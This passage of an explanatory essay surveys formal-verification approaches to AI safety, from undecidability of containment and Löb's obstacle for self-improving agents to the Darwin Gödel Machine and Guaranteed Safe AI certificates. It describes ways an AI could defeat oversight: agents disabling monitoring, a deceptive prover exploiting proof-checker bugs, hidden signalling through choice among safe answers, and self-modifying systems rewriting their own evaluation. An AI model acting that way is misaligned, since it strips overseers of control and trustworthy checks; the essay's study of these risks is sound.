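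The problem can be undecidable even for a developer who has to contain only one particular system, not every possible program. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence can simulate any other program and takes the state of the world as its input. No algorithm can predict what such a machine will do on every input, even if the developer knows every line of its code. They also argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change cannot be so restricted.

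The argument is weaker against a cautious controller. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment so that the controller must allow every harmless action, which is like requiring Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper to admit every safe program. They conclude that, at best, the controller will have an arbitrarily small but positive error rate. But those errors could all be refusals of harmless actions, in which case nobody would be harmed. One can also restrict what a machine can do without restricting how it thinks, as in the PocketFlow proof.

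Their case is stronger on what counts as harm. The proof treats harming humans as a single explicit operation, which a monitor could in principle block, but in practice a machine could cause harm through a sequence of ordinary operations, such as sending persuasive messages. A controller that refused every sequence it could not prove harmless might refuse almost everything useful.

Alfonseca and colleagues used the busy beaver problem to show how hard such predictions are in practice, even for very simple computers. The problem is to find which machine with a given number of internal states writes the most symbols before halting. For five states, they reported a leading machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps and about 40 others that were believed to run forever, though no one had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. Better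 provers had extended what people could decide, but no algorithm can solve the problem for every number of states.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people run billions of programs without formal guarantees and rarely worry, with good reason. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, because it is harder to make assumptions about its behaviour.

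In *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and his co-author Mario Brcic make a wider case, surveying limits on containing, verifying and explaining AI systems. If all these limits are real, a developer who cannot predict a system cannot rely on understanding or verifying it instead.

He argues in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) that whatever checks a system must itself be checked, and so must whatever checks the checker. This regress is a real problem, and it rules out absolute certainty. Fonseca and colleagues found, for example, that IronFleet's build tool could accept an incorrect program after the prover crashed. But the last checker in the chain can be far simpler than the AI. Several teams can independently write small proof checkers and compare their results, though a small trusted base remains.

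*Unpredictability of AI* (2019) gives a short proof that people cannot accurately predict the decisions of a system smarter than any person. If someone could, they could make the same decisions themselves and would be as smart as the system, a contradiction. This is a good reason to distrust a safety case that depends on people anticipating everything a superintelligence might try. But ruling out one event does not require predicting every decision. A chess player who cannot predict any of a strong engine's moves can still prove that it will never play an illegal one, if a simple program rejects illegal moves. Yampolskiy also allows that statistical predictions can do better than chance.

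*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that for some decisions of a superintelligence, no explanation could be both fully accurate and comprehensible to people. A certificate partly avoids this problem, because a machine can check a proof that no person could follow. But people would still have to understand the specification, and they could not judge whether it covered a danger they could not comprehend.

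### Designing systems that people can check

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark have argued for building provably safe systems. In reply to the halting problem, Omohundro argues that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software, because engineers can design their software so that its safety is provable.

This is a good answer to the theorem, and it fits Pérez-Acle's own result about cautious gatekeepers. An operator can refuse any program that comes without a proof. Someone who writes a useful program usually has a reason to think it works, and a proof is that reason spelled out, so useful programs are likely to be easier to prove safe than programs chosen at random. The answer is less helpful for the AI model itself, because the model's behaviour comes from training and its developers did not design it to make a proof possible.

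In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose using only AI systems that are guaranteed to halt. Developers would start with a few components that they had proved to have the desired property and combine them in ways that preserve it. Many neural networks already halt, since they perform a fixed number of operations for each input. A separate function could then judge every output and replace any unacceptable one with a harmless default, though writing that function would be the hard part.

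Putting a model in a loop, as agents do, can remove the guarantee that it will stop. An agent may continue until the model produces a stop signal, which might never come. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the system to stop after a fixed number of steps, and a reward that falls the longer the system runs, until no result would be worth continuing for. The counter is more reliable, because the falling reward works only if the system acts to maximise it.

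Guaranteed halting makes a program's other properties decidable only if its inputs are also limited. Melo and colleagues make the claim without that second condition. Pérez-Acle describes a program that takes a number n, runs another program M for n steps, and outputs 1 if M has halted by then and 0 otherwise. Pérez-Acle's program halts on every input, but deciding whether it ever outputs 1 means deciding whether M ever halts.

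If inputs have limited length, a developer could in principle test them all, but an input of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of plain text, has around 10³⁰¹ possible values. Some methods can avoid testing every input by exploiting a network's structure. However, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a proof that verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a decidable question may still be intractable, and that a system guaranteed to halt may still be misaligned.

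The guarantee would also have to cover what happens after the system halts. An agent that stops after an hour and restarts with the files it left behind is in effect still running. Its operator would need to erase those files or prove that no sequence of sessions leads to the forbidden event.

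## Self-improving systems that must prove their successors safe

A proof about a program stops applying when a developer changes or replaces the program. The seL4 team had to repair its proof after adding a feature. Similarly, the miles Waymo's cars had already driven gave no evidence about the school bus fault that a later update introduced. An AI system that rewrote itself could make changes far faster than people could check them.

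The system might instead preserve the guarantee by proving each new version safe before switching to it. If the first version is safe, and every safe version switches only to another safe one, then by induction all versions are safe.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Its initial software has two parts. One interacts with the outside world, using any ordinary learning method. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial program, the rewards and whatever the designers know about the environment. This second part looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it now would bring higher expected utility than leaving the software alone. When it finds both, the machine switches to the new program, which may have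 a completely different proof searcher.

"Leaving the software alone" includes continuing to search, so the proof must also show that it isn't worth waiting for a better rewrite. Schmidhuber therefore calls these rewrites globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the initial search strategy.

A rewrite can raise a machine's expected utility and still make a bad event more likely. Suppose a rewrite would add 10 units of reward but also a 1% chance of deleting a database, and the designers set the penalty for a deletion at 500 units. The expected penalty is 5 units, less than the added reward, so the machine could prove the rewrite useful and adopt it. To support a claim that a deletion will not happen again, the designers would have to require a proof of exactly that.

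The machine must also ignore every improvement it cannot prove. Schmidhuber didn't consider this a great loss, because without a proof "humans cannot do much either". *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that any procedure that accepts updates only with a proof in one fixed, sound system rejects infinitely many improvements. In the paper's example, a program scores 1 if it eventually outputs the right answer and 0 if it never does. Proving that a new program beats an old one therefore requires proving that the old one will never output that answer, and because of the halting problem there is often no such proof. For safety, this limitation may be acceptable, since an operator can keep the old version.

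### An agent that acts only on proofs

The AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff examined the handover from a system to its successor in a 2013 draft. The draft's announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, describes "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

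Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove, in some mathematical theory T, that the action is safe. The agent is considering building a successor that also uses T and follows the same rule. Building the successor is itself an action, so the agent must first prove that whatever the successor does will be safe.

If the successor could take only a few known actions, the agent could check each of them. But the reason for building a more capable successor is that it will find actions the agent has not thought of. All the agent knows about such an action is that the successor will have found a proof in T that it is safe. To conclude that the action is safe, the agent would have to prove that T's proofs are reliable, which it cannot do.

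### Löb's theorem and the obstacle

Write T ⊢ φ for "T proves the statement φ", and □φ for the statement, within T, that such a proof exists. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that for any theory T that includes ordinary arithmetic,

if T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

A theory T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only if T can prove φ itself.

The derivation uses a self-referring sentence, much like the programs that work with a copy of their own text. Assume that T ⊢ (□φ → φ).

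1. A standard construction provides a sentence ψ for which T ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). In effect, ψ means "if T proves this sentence, then φ".
2. If T proves ψ, it also proves □ψ, because checking a proof is a finite calculation. From ψ and □ψ it then proves φ. T is strong enough to formalise this reasoning, so T ⊢ (□ψ → □φ).
3. Combining this with the assumption gives T ⊢ (□ψ → φ).
4. By step 1, that is equivalent to ψ, so T ⊢ ψ.
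5. Since T proves ψ, it proves □ψ. With step 3, this gives T ⊢ φ.

To approve its successor on general grounds, the agent needs T ⊢ (□Safe(b) → Safe(b)) for every action b. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove Safe(b) for every action, including deleting the production database, regardless of what the action does. If the agent trusted the successor's proofs on every subject, φ could be "0 = 1", and T would prove that contradiction and, from it, every other statement.

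A consistent theory therefore cannot supply this trust. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, is worse than the one facing the cautious gatekeeper. The gatekeeper refuses some safe programs but can admit plenty of others, while this agent cannot approve even an exact copy of itself on the ground that the copy reasons correctly. Applied strictly, its rule would also prevent it from leaving itself switched on, because its later actions will depend on proofs it has not found yet. A Gödel machine has the same problem whenever the value of a rewrite depends on what the new version will later prove.

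Limiting the length of proofs does not remove the obstacle. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of length at most k. If a theory proves that, for all large k, a statement is true whenever it has a proof of length at most k, then for large enough k the theory proves the statement within that length. For one particular length, the agent could check every possible proof to confirm that none leads to a false conclusion, but it would then have done the successor's searching itself.

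That paper uses the theorem to show how two programs can cooperate when each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. The trust does no harm there because finding the proof makes the program cooperate and so makes the statement true, whereas finding a proof that deleting a database is safe does not make the deletion safe.

Agents built on language models do not choose their actions by proof, so they can build successors despite the obstacle. However, it still prevents a developer from getting a guarantee by having such a system verify the reasoning of the next one.

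### Trusting a successor less

One way out is to give each successor a weaker theory. Start with a theory T₀. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can trust a successor that uses T₉₉, because T₁₀₀ assumes that whatever T₉₉ proves is true and doesn't have to assume this about itself. After 100 handovers, the agent uses T₀ and the series has no weaker theory for its successor. This would take eight years and four months for a system replaced monthly, and less than two hours for one that rewrote itself every minute. Starting with a higher-numbered theory only delays the point at which the theories run out. Each successor can also prove less than the one before, even though the system is meant to improve itself.

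Parametric polymorphism avoids this decline by giving every version the same theory. The theory uses an unspecified whole number κ (kappa). It also assumes that if κ is above zero and the theory proves something about κ, the same thing is true of κ − 1. The agent takes an action only if it can prove that no harm will follow within κ steps.

The agent can now approve an exact copy of itself. If κ is zero, there are no steps in which harm could happen. If κ is above zero, the handover takes one step, which the agent checks directly. The copy will then act only on proofs of κ harmless steps, and by the added assumption those proofs guarantee at least κ − 1 harmless steps. Adding the handover step gives the required κ. The copy can approve its own successor by the same argument.

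An outside engineer can conclude more than the agent can. If the rest of the theory is true, the added assumption holds whatever number κ stands for, so each proof covers any number of steps. The agent cannot conclude this, because it cannot prove that κ is greater than zero. The method also works only for safety properties. An agent with an unfinished task could never prove "The task will be finished within κ steps", even if it was about to finish, because the statement is false when κ is zero. According to the 2013 announcement, technical methods can avoid the obstacle but only partly resolve the underlying puzzles, and the draft left open how a self-modifying agent that reasons with probabilities should make decisions.

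Probability offers another way to weaken the trust. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced logical induction, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats the probabilities as market prices and sets them so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited gains while risking a limited amount. In time, the procedure comes to trust its own future judgement. Roughly, if it learns that it will later give a statement a probability of at least 90%, it gives the statement at least about 90% now. Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because the trust is only approximate.

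But the result holds only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that takes, and the calculation is far too slow for practical use. It also concerns beliefs about mathematics, and tells us little about what a successor with those beliefs would do. An approximate guarantee can fail at each handover. Over unlimited handovers, as with yearly hazards, the chances of error would have to shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) weakens the requirement to approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. Anyone relying on such a result would need a new argument once the period ended.

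### An outside verifier and a fixed invariant

Engineers can avoid the question of self-trust by having a small verifier, which the system cannot change, control every update. The system may propose any new version, but the verifier installs it only if it comes with a proof, in one fixed theory, that the version satisfies one fixed invariant. If the first version satisfies the invariant, so does every later one.

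This works because each certificate concerns a specific statement about a specific program. The verifier checks it line by line without needing to assume that whatever T proves is true. The engineers have to trust T, but they do not have to prove inside T that T is sound, which Löb's theorem rules out if T is consistent. Successors do not get weaker either, because each is judged by the same theory.

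The invariant could even be the tiling agent's own rule that every version acts only on proofs in T. The verifier would confirm that the new program follows the rule, and the engineers, who already trust T, would make the step from "proved safe" to "safe". But no version could ever act on a proof in a stronger theory, even if it had good reasons to adopt that theory.

The invariant has to rule out the harmful event by itself, since the verifier checks nothing else. It also has to protect the verifier. Otherwise, a version that satisfied every other requirement could still alter the checking program, or install code by another route, and produce a successor that nobody had checked. OpenAI's discovery that its agents could disable monitoring shows that this is a practical concern.

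A fixed invariant passes its mistakes on to every successor along with its protections. If it forbids deleting data from one database and the company later adds a second, every version could delete data from the second and still have a valid certificate. Somebody must be able to correct the invariant, and whoever has that power becomes part of the trusted base.

Finally, it must be possible to prove that useful successors satisfy the invariant. This is hard if the invariant describes how a neural network with new weights will behave, but much easier if it describes the software around the network. The PocketFlow proof covers every action an AI can request, so it still applies when someone replaces the model, unless they also change the framework or give the AI another way to act.

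Gumbau Mezquita describes the drawbacks of two versions of this approach. Designers can escape his impossibility result by limiting the system to a small, fixed set of permitted changes, but the system then loses some of its capacity to improve. If the system instead has to halt after each change until a verifier has checked it, the system is unavailable during the check, and nobody can predict how long that will take.

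*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes a working example of fixed checking. Its agents write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language with a built-in proof checker, and can rewrite code close to the part that scores them. The final score therefore does not depend on their own reports of success. A fixed program rechecks each proof, together with the original problem statement, using a trusted copy of Lean. It also rejects proofs that contain certain commands, so that an agent cannot swap in an easier theorem. This protects the scores from false claims, but it does not show that a rewritten agent is safe, because the program checks only the agents' mathematics.

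### The Darwin Gödel Machine: benchmark tests in place of proof

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replace proof with experiment. Their system tries a change and measures the result. They argue that in practice nobody can prove that a change to an AI system will be beneficial. For example, a new testing tool sounds helpful for a coding agent, but it may confuse the model that has to use it.

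It starts with one simple coding agent built on a language model whose weights stay fixed. In each round, an agent from an archive studies records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the success rate had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

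The improvements transferred to another benchmark and to other models. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used in that run, and the gains of an agent developed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet persisted when the researchers substituted other models. Small tests overstated the results, however. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, the score reached 38%, more than seven points above the score on the full benchmark.

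None of these scores measures safety. Even if an agent had done nothing harmful in 200 tasks, by the rule of three it might still do harm in up to 1.5% of similar ones. Keeping poor performers is a sensible way to search for better code, and the line that led to the best SWE-bench agent included two versions that scored below their parents. The same policy would be dangerous for safety, since an unsafe version can do damage before a better one replaces it. Zhang and colleagues ran all their agents in isolated environments with time limits and recorded every change. They found no harmful behaviour, but warned that if the benchmarks left out properties such as safety, misalignment could grow over generations.

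Moser and colleagues prove that repeated updates can go wrong even when no agent cheats. Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks and a time limit. The first version solves all ten, but too slowly, so it scores zero. The next solves one task quickly, eight slowly and one not at all. Its measured score rises to one, but the number of tasks it can solve without the time limit falls to nine. After five such updates, the measured score is five, and the system can solve only five tasks even without the time limit. A gate that compared the measured scores without error would have approved all five updates.

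They recommend repeating the evaluation from time to time with a longer limit, which would expose the loss in this example. It is unclear how well this works against a system that adapts to the schedule. A longer limit would also not reveal dangers that the benchmark does not measure.

Later systems allowed changes to more of the parts that the Darwin Gödel Machine had kept fixed. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task, so a test before release cannot cover every version that users will meet. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found that an agent's benchmark score can be a poor guide to its potential for further self-improvement, so they direct the search with a measure based on the agent's descendants. A safety test has the same limitation, because it assesses only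 the version tested, not the versions that will come from it.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents can also rewrite the procedure that produces improvements. The agents added features such as lasting memory and records of their own performance. When the researchers moved improved agents from reviewing papers and designing robot rewards to grading mathematics, nearly all the benefit came from the better improvement procedure. The tests and the underlying language models stayed fixed, and the researchers do not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement.

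They note that a fully self-referential system should, in principle, also be able to modify its evaluation. That would remove the one fixed check that an outside verifier depends on while everything else changes. The 2025 paper on the Darwin Gödel Machine had suggested exploring the opposite arrangement, in which an unmodifiable part of the system can evaluate and halt the rest.

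## Guaranteed Safe AI: a proposal for proving that an AI system's actions are harmless

A fixed verifier can control which new versions of a system an operator installs, but each version still acts in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking those actions too. An AI system could recommend any action, but the action would not take effect until a machine had checked evidence that it was acceptably safe. Its 17 authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, along with Tegmark and Omohundro, who had made a bolder version of the argument a year earlier.

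The PocketFlow proof blocks only forbidden actions that the framework can recognise, such as opening a file outside a chosen folder. Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees about consequences, such as a power cut or an injured patient.

### World model, specification and verifier

Suppose a company lets an AI agent trade with its money. Each trade gains or loses $1 million, and the company fails if its net losses ever reach $10 million. The world model gives the probability of each result. The specification might require the chance of failure to be below 0.1%. The verifier checks a certificate that, according to the world model, the agent's strategy meets this specification.

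1. The agent proposes a strategy and supplies a certificate for it.
2. If the certificate fails the check, the agent places no trades and the company's money stays in the bank.
3. If the certificate passes, the agent trades while a monitor compares the results with the model. If losses are more common than the model predicts, the monitor suspends the agent.

An automated trader is easy to suspend, but switching off the controller of a moving car is unsafe. Such a system also needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state.

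Each component can be more or less rigorous. A world model might be a trained simulator that nobody understands, a set of causal models that experts have audited, or a description proved consistent with the laws of physics. Specifications range from the verdicts of human judges to a complete formal account of what people want. The weakest verifiers only run tests. For a strong guarantee, Dalrymple and colleagues require at least a known limit on how much of the system's behaviour remains unchecked, and preferably a proven bound on the probability of harm.

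### The case for requiring a proof

Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. As engineers later came to understand structures much better, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade. The need for theory may be greater with AI because a capable agent, unlike a bridge, might search for a weakness in its safeguards.

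A proof remains valid however hard anyone searches for a counterexample. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) point out in *Provably safe systems* that even a superintelligence cannot prove a mathematical falsehood or do what is provably impossible. The verifier can therefore check an action without anyone understanding the AI's neural network or trusting its intentions. This avoids the main difficulty with retrained models, which is that they may behave well only because they recognise a test.

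Tegmark and Omohundro imagine terrorists using AI to design and release a deadly virus. The design software, the chips it runs on, the machine that makes the DNA and the drones that spread the virus would each operate only with a proof of safety, so the attackers would have to get past all of them. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) said he wanted harm to be "impossible according to the laws of physics". This would require makers of powerful hardware everywhere to build machines that run only programs proved safe.

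Dalrymple and colleagues make a more modest claim, because their guarantees may be probabilistic and always depend on a world model. They also argue that a regulator can challenge assumptions that a developer has written down, and that rival countries can check the same certificate without trusting each other. Once good specifications and tools exist, verifying another system might take little work, whereas a developer must repeat a testing campaign for every new model.

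One objection to the proposal is that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that their proposal makes its assumptions explicit. They add that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough for a sufficiently accurate model to be possible. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because an attacker has to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a defender has to bound the results of every plan the verifier might allow.

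### Checking a certificate without trusting its author

Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some trial and error, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 = 8,051. The check works even if the person who found the factors is cleverer than the checker, or dishonest. Similarly, finding a formal proof may take great ingenuity, but a simple program can check it line by line, because each line must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules.

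In proof-carrying code, which George Necula developed in the 1990s, a program's author finds a proof that the program has certain properties, and the recipient only has to check it. Necula first used it to prove modest properties, such as that a program handles each type of data correctly. Tegmark and Omohundro want AI to produce proofs of much more ambitious properties. They expect the most powerful deployed systems to be ordinary programs written with the help of neural networks, because the networks themselves are too messy to verify.

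In a second talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) said that a proof checker needs only 300 lines of Python. He reported that AI could produce both the code and its proof from a human-written specification in 82% of cases in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. A low success rate wastes computing time but doesn't make the accepted programs less safe, since the checker rejects the failures. However, writing the specification for a real system is often the hard part.

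Even short checkers can contain flaws. The proof assistant Coq once confused different cases of a data type if there were more than 256 of them, which made it possible to prove a false statement. Honest mathematicians would hardly ever run into such a flaw, so years of ordinary use might not expose it, but a deceptive prover could search for it. Since anything follows from a contradiction, one such flaw could let the prover certify any action.

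Training could unintentionally encourage such a search. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Dalrymple says that AI companies could train models using feedback from a trusted proof checker. He expects this to be much harder to game than ordinary tests, because a proof must cover every case. But training that rewards accepted proofs also rewards any successful exploit of the checker. A company could reduce this risk by training against one checker and using several others, written independently, to approve real actions. A false certificate would then pass only if it exploited a flaw in each of them.

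Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal and now directs ARIA's programme on the subject, would like researchers to verify the checkers too. Ammann (2026) says in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that the checkers' soundness matters even more once people use AI to generate proofs at scale.

A dishonest prover can also send hidden information, perhaps to another AI system, by choosing among safe answers, even if the checker is perfect. If 1,024 plans satisfy the specification, the choice can convey ten bits. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Few practical tasks have only one acceptable answer, so she would also accept a limit on how much information the choice can convey.

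### A certificate worked in full

Suppose that, according to the world model, each trade loses $1 million with probability 0.3 and gains $1 million with probability 0.7, regardless of earlier trades. Let x be the company's net loss so far in millions of dollars, which is negative when the company has made a profit. The company starts at x = 0 and fails if x reaches 10. The number of trades is unlimited, so the verifier cannot check every possible sequence.

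The agent supplies this function as a certificate:

V(x) = (7/3)^(x − 10)

The verifier has to check three facts about it.

- V is never negative.
- V is 1 when x is 10.
- The expected value of V does not rise from one trade to the next. A loss multiplies V by 7/3 and a gain multiplies it by 3/7, so its expected value after a trade is 0.3 × (7/3)V + 0.7 × (3/7)V = 0.7V + 0.3V = V.

Now suppose trading stops for good if x reaches 10, which leaves V at 1 from then on. After any number of trades, the expected value of V is still no more than its starting value, V(0). Runs in which the company has failed contribute 1 each to that average, and other runs contribute at least zero. The proportion of runs that have failed therefore cannot exceed V(0):

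chance of ever losing $10 million ≤ (3/7)¹⁰ ≈ 0.02%

This holds for any number of trades. It is well below the 0.1% limit, so the verifier approves the strategy.

A process whose expected value never rises is called a supermartingale. Here the agent could find V with some algebra, but for a complicated system it might train a neural network to find one. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 statement of her programme's aims, that such certificates are far easier to check than to find. The verifier does not need to know how the agent found V.

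### When the proof is valid and the model is wrong

Every step of that proof remains valid if the world model is wrong, but the company might then be in much more danger.

| What trading is really like | Chance of eventually losing $10 million |
|---|---|
| Each trade has a 30% chance of a loss, as modelled | 0.02% |
| Each trade has a 45% chance of a loss | 13% |
| Each trade has a 50% chance of a loss | Certain |
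| Each trade has a 30% chance of a loss, but the owners withdraw every profit | Certain |

In the last case the probabilities are right, but the model leaves out what the owners do. Without withdrawals, early profits accumulate and make failure less and less likely. If the owners withdraw every profit, x never falls below zero, and an unlucky run eventually uses up the $10 million, after about 21,000 trades on average. If the model had included the owners' behaviour, the verifier would have rejected the certificate, because V would be expected to rise by 40% on each trade made when x is zero.

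A shorter period would help. When the model includes withdrawals, the expected value of V rises by at most 0.4 × V(0) per trade, so the chance of failure within the first 100 trades is still below 0.9%. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited time and requiring a new verification before it continues. The company would have to start each new calculation from its actual losses at that point.

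The proposal also includes a simple way to allow for errors in the model. If the probability that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a system proven to satisfy its specification for n steps should do so in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If a system makes one decision a minute and ε is one in 10,000, that probability is at least about 87% over a day. The estimate of ε has to come from evidence about the world, not from the proof.

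Ammann prefers a conservative model, which covers a range of possibilities instead of predicting exactly what will happen. The model for the trading company could allow any chance of a loss up to 40%, even if a hostile rival chose a new value before each trade. The function (3/2)^(x − 10) is a valid certificate for this model because its expected value stays the same when the chance of a loss is 40% and falls when the chance is lower. This certificate limits the chance of failure to (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%.

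This bound is about 80 times weaker than the first one, but it covers far more situations. It exceeds the 0.1% limit, so the verifier would reject a strategy that might be safe. The bound would still be wrong if the true chance of a loss were 45%. A conservative model makes a guarantee less sensitive to error, but someone has to justify where its limits are set.

### Bounding harm when several models are plausible

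Bengio's approach keeps many theories about the world and updates their probabilities as evidence arrives. Doing this exactly is usually too slow, so Dalrymple and colleagues discuss training neural networks to approximate it. The approximation should become more accurate with more computation.

In 2024 Bengio and colleagues also derived bounds on the probability of harm when nobody knows which theory is right. In a simplified version for the trading company, suppose there is initially a 90% probability that each trade has a 30% chance of a loss, and a 10% probability that the chance is 45%. Averaging the two theories gives a 1.4% chance of failure, but if the worse theory is true, the chance is 13%. A cautious gatekeeper uses the worst figure from any theory that is still plausible, so it initially blocks the agent from trading.

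It can learn from records of similar trades. Suppose it discards a theory once the theory's probability falls to a hundredth of its starting value. It might discard the true theory by bad luck, but the chance is at most 1%, however long it collects evidence. The proof is much like the one for V. If a theory is true, the ratio of its starting probability to its current probability never rises in expectation. The ratio starts at 1, so it has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100.

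If 30% of the recorded trades lose money, about 100 records are typically enough to discard the worse theory. The gatekeeper's figure for the chance of failure then falls to 0.02%, but the gatekeeper also has to allow for the 1% chance of discarding the true theory. Reducing that 1% to 0.01% would take about 200 records.

This handles uncertainty better than choosing one model and hoping it is right. But the true theory has to be on the list from the start, and neither of these theories includes owners who withdraw profits. Somebody also still has to define harm. Bengio and colleagues left open how to turn their results into practical safeguards.

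### Whether anyone can model what matters

Andrew Dickson, who wrote a detailed critique of both proposals, objects that nobody has such a proof for any physical system in use. A proof that a drone could never hurt anyone would be worth a lot of money, so he thinks somebody would have produced one if it were remotely practical.

His best example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that the landing software would not fail because of certain internal faults. They did not prove that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Eliminating every software failure would therefore reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

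The closest thing to a counterexample is a 2012 to 2017 project by DARPA, the American defence research agency. According to Ammann, its teams built formally verified flight-control software, including some for a helicopter that carries people, and expert attackers could not break it. This is good evidence that proofs can protect software in a physical machine from hackers, but a proof about the software does not show that the helicopter won't crash.

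The lack of examples Dickson points to is strong evidence that such proofs have so far taken too much work or been too difficult. It is weaker evidence about the future, because AI is greatly reducing the work needed to produce proofs. Dickson accepts that AI will help with proofs but doubts that it will help enough with models and specifications, which he considers the harder part. Ammann expects AI assistants to suggest parts of a model and find cases missing from it, while people check the result. She would not let AI do all the modelling, since a mistaken or dishonest system could then build its errors into the guarantee.

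Even a good model needs data about the situation it describes. Dickson points out that researchers in one project needed 1.4 petabytes to map about a millionth of a human brain. Ammann replies that precise starting conditions matter only for precise predictions. An engineer does not need to know a temperature's exact value to prove that it stays below 50 degrees.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the 2024 paper took shape and was offered co-authorship, complains that supporters of the approach change the scope of their claims. They talk about well-understood, closed systems when arguing that it is feasible, but about general AI systems that use language and interact with people when arguing that it is necessary. He also thinks that anyone who really had a guarantee would not need to monitor whether it was holding.

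His point about scope is a fair criticism of the more ambitious claims. Ammann accepts that the approach is unsuitable for chatbots and recommends it for tasks such as managing power grids and supply chains. His point about monitoring is less persuasive, because the assumptions behind a guarantee can fail and are worth monitoring. But the guarantee then also depends on the monitor detecting a failure in time for the backup to work.

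### DNA synthesis as a test case

Laboratories can order DNA with almost any sequence, and a malicious customer might order part of a dangerous virus. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a system that would approve a sequence only after verifying that its risk of harmful use is below a conservative limit. Whether this is possible depends on what "harmful" means.

| Specification for the machine | What the proof has to model | What it could miss |
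|---|---|---|
| Make no sequence on a list of known pathogens | The machine and its software | A dangerous sequence that is not on the list |
| Make nothing that helps a virus enter human cells | How proteins interact with the surface of a cell | Harm by other means, such as a toxin |
| Make nothing that could harm people's health | Human bodies and what people do with the product | Anything the model gets wrong |

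Dickson is considering the broadest specification. He argues that precisely predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating a whole human body for years. One of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes of the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Ammann replies that showing a virus cannot infect people would only require checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and proving that no pair lets the virus in. Nobody would need to predict how often a patient will cough. The machine would reject anything that failed this check, including some useful gene therapies.

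Ammann's proposal greatly reduces what has to be modelled, but it needs a model of protein interactions that never misses a dangerous pair. Occasional errors might not matter much with ordinary customers, but a malicious designer with a capable AI system could search for a protein that the model wrongly classifies as harmless. Ammann admits that the full scheme, which would also involve preparing antibodies against potential threats, is beyond current capabilities.

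Checking sequences against a list is much more realistic, and Dalrymple and colleagues mention, as an early goal, machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a guarantee resembles the narrow claim that one particular database will never be deleted again. The machine's maker might be able to prove that it cannot make the listed pathogens, but a slightly altered virus could still cause the harm that people wanted to prevent.

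A buyer or inspector would also need to know that the machine in the laboratory is the one described in the proof. Dickson notes that the machine might have a manufacturing defect or a secret modification. Cryptographic signatures can link a certificate to a particular program, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest hardware that erases its secret keys if anyone tampers with it. Both methods rely on the hardware working as described. Ammann's 2026 statement still lists this problem as needing further research.

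### People as part of the world model

Many of the ways a highly capable AI could cause harm involve persuading somebody to help. Ammann says the approach is meant for systems that may be able to exploit human psychology, so a critic asked her how anyone could build a sound, conservative model of human psychology.

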